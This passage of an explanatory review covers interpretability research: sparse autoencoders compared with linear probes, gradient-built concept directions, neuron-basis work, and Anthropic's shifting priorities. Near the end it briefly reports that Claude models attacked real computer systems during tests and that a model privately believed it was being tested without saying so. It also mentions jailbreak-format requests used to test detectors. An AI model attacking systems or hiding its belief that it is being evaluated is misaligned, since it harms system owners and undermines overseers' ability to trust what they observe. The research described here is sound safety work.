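By 2025 the debate had shifted from whether latents are interpretable to whether they are useful. That March, a Google DeepMind team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which described attempts to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 chat model, including requests in jailbreak formats absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar formats. The best single latent could not fit even the training set. A classifier with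 about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap.

The result matters because a dictionary ought to help with new formats in particular. If a latent represented harmful intent, it should have transferred better than a probe that could pick up any quirk of its training examples. DeepMind's team made autoencoder research a lower priority because of it.

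That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith and seven other members of the team, described a wider move away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that the team now tests its work on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models that stand in for the safety problems it cares about. By that standard, better reconstruction at the same sparsity would count as progress only if it also improved performance on such a task.

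In the position paper cited in the first section, Peng and colleagues reply that these tests use autoencoders for the wrong job. If the concept is known and labelled examples exist, a probe can train on that concept directly, and a dictionary trained without labels can at best match it. But a dictionary can suggest concepts that people haven't thought of and so couldn't train a probe for. For example, researchers can list the latents that differ most between two sets of texts, then test the suggested concepts by other means.

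This account of the detection results is fair, but it makes the quality of the descriptions more important. A researcher who already knows the concept can check a latent against labels, but in discovery the latent's description is the finding, so a wrong description is a false discovery. Checking a surprising latent before anyone reports it is therefore one of the best-justified uses of gradient search, because it needs few runs and an unexpected trigger could change the conclusion.

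### Features learned from gradients

For a concept that is known in advance, it is also possible to build a single direction and skip the dictionary. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared six ways of doing this. To build a direction for gender, for example, they take a sentence that continues with "she" and compare that word with "he" in the same place. Each sentence i gives one signal for the actual word, Fᵢ, and one for the alternative, Aᵢ. The simplest estimate of the direction averages the differences:

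d = (1/N) Σᵢ oᵢ (Fᵢ − Aᵢ)

Here oᵢ is 1 or −1, so that all the differences point the same way. The signal can be the activation, or the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to either the activation or the model's weights. The other three methods use the same signals but replace the average with an autoencoder that has only one unit.

Across 15 tasks and ten models, averaged activations were best at detecting a concept. Gradients were best at changing the output, and averaged weight gradients were the most effective. Using weight gradients requires editing the model's weights, but averaged activation gradients gave most of the same improvement without editing them. The one-unit autoencoder consistently made detection worse and did not reliably improve the interventions.

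The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering with it. Suppose the activations for "she" and "he" differ by (3, 1), but the model's preference between the words depends only on the second coordinate. The first coordinate separates the two cases by three times as much as the second, so a detector should use it. For steering, a step of length 1 along the gradient, which is (0, 1), changes the preference by 1, while the same step along the activation difference changes it by 1/√10, or about 0.32.

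Drechsel and Herbold also tested latents from public autoencoders. Choosing the latent using activations just before the target word made interventions stronger in most models, but they were still much weaker than those of the gradient-based methods. The ordinary autoencoder loss does not favour directions that affect the output, a problem the gradient-aware autoencoder described earlier was designed to correct.

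Drechsel and Herbold use gradients to construct a direction from fixed text, whereas prompt search uses them to change the text while the direction stays fixed. The two methods could be used together, since a direction built from "she" and "he" might also respond to names, occupations or formal writing, and prompt search could look for such triggers. Drechsel and Herbold's method cannot find a concept that the researcher left out of the comparison.

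### The case for plain neurons

Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, raises a more fundamental objection to the reason for training a dictionary at all. It argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. With changes to the architecture of InceptionV1, an image model, but not to its size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job.

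That is far from the median score of 0 that Bricken and colleagues found for neurons. Some of the difference probably comes from the models and from better tools for reading them, but some comes from the standard used. Cammarata notes that the share depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing, and the 2023 ratings covered weak activations as well as strong ones.

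Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each forward pass, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Bushnaq's warning applies here too. With the invented figures from the earlier example, a 2.9 per cent rise from a loss of 2.0 would be like cutting the training compute to about a third. The weak activations may therefore still matter, though less than the strong ones.

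Research agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Another model used the description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy would probably be lower with near misses in place of random text.

The more relevant result for prompt search is that text written from the descriptions, without gradients, activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In ContextBench, text that GPT-4o wrote from descriptions of latents almost always did worse than gradient search, but GPT-4o used Neuronpedia's descriptions and could not run experiments. Agents that can test their guesses on the model may now be a serious alternative to gradient search, and their output is readable from the start. The two results come from different models and different kinds of unit, so they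 do not show which approach would work better on the same latent.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at spotting harmful text, but did worse than most classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, without needing training.

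For 82 per cent of the autoencoder latents that Templeton and colleagues examined in Claude 3 Sonnet, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the latent, so most of these latents do not simply duplicate a neuron. Latents and neurons could both be interpretable and still divide the model's computation differently. Prompt search works on both, since it requires only a number to maximize. Running it on a latent and on its closest neuron would show whether the latent is more specific.

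### Anthropic's current priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from the programme behind its 2023 and 2024 studies. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on understanding neural networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

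Part of the reason is greater demand for reading models' activations. Claude models have attacked real computer systems during tests, and investigators wanted to know what the models were representing when they acted. Lindsey also expects written reasoning to reveal less as models improve, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. But neither is a reason to prefer one tool for reading activations over another.

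*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned dictionary with ordinary language. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used it to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed these with other techniques. The method explains a whole activation at once, so there are no latents to label. However, the training rewards only reconstruction, so a description can help rebuild the activation without being accurate. A latent is easier to check, because its label gives a definite prediction of which text will activate it.

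Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders alongside these methods. In the June edition of its informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2026), three Anthropic fellows call them a valuable tool and present a version that works with averages over a whole turn of conversation. Existing prompt searches would need adapting for such a latent, because its value depends on every token in the turn. One strong word would have little effect, so the search would have to produce a whole message on the right subject.
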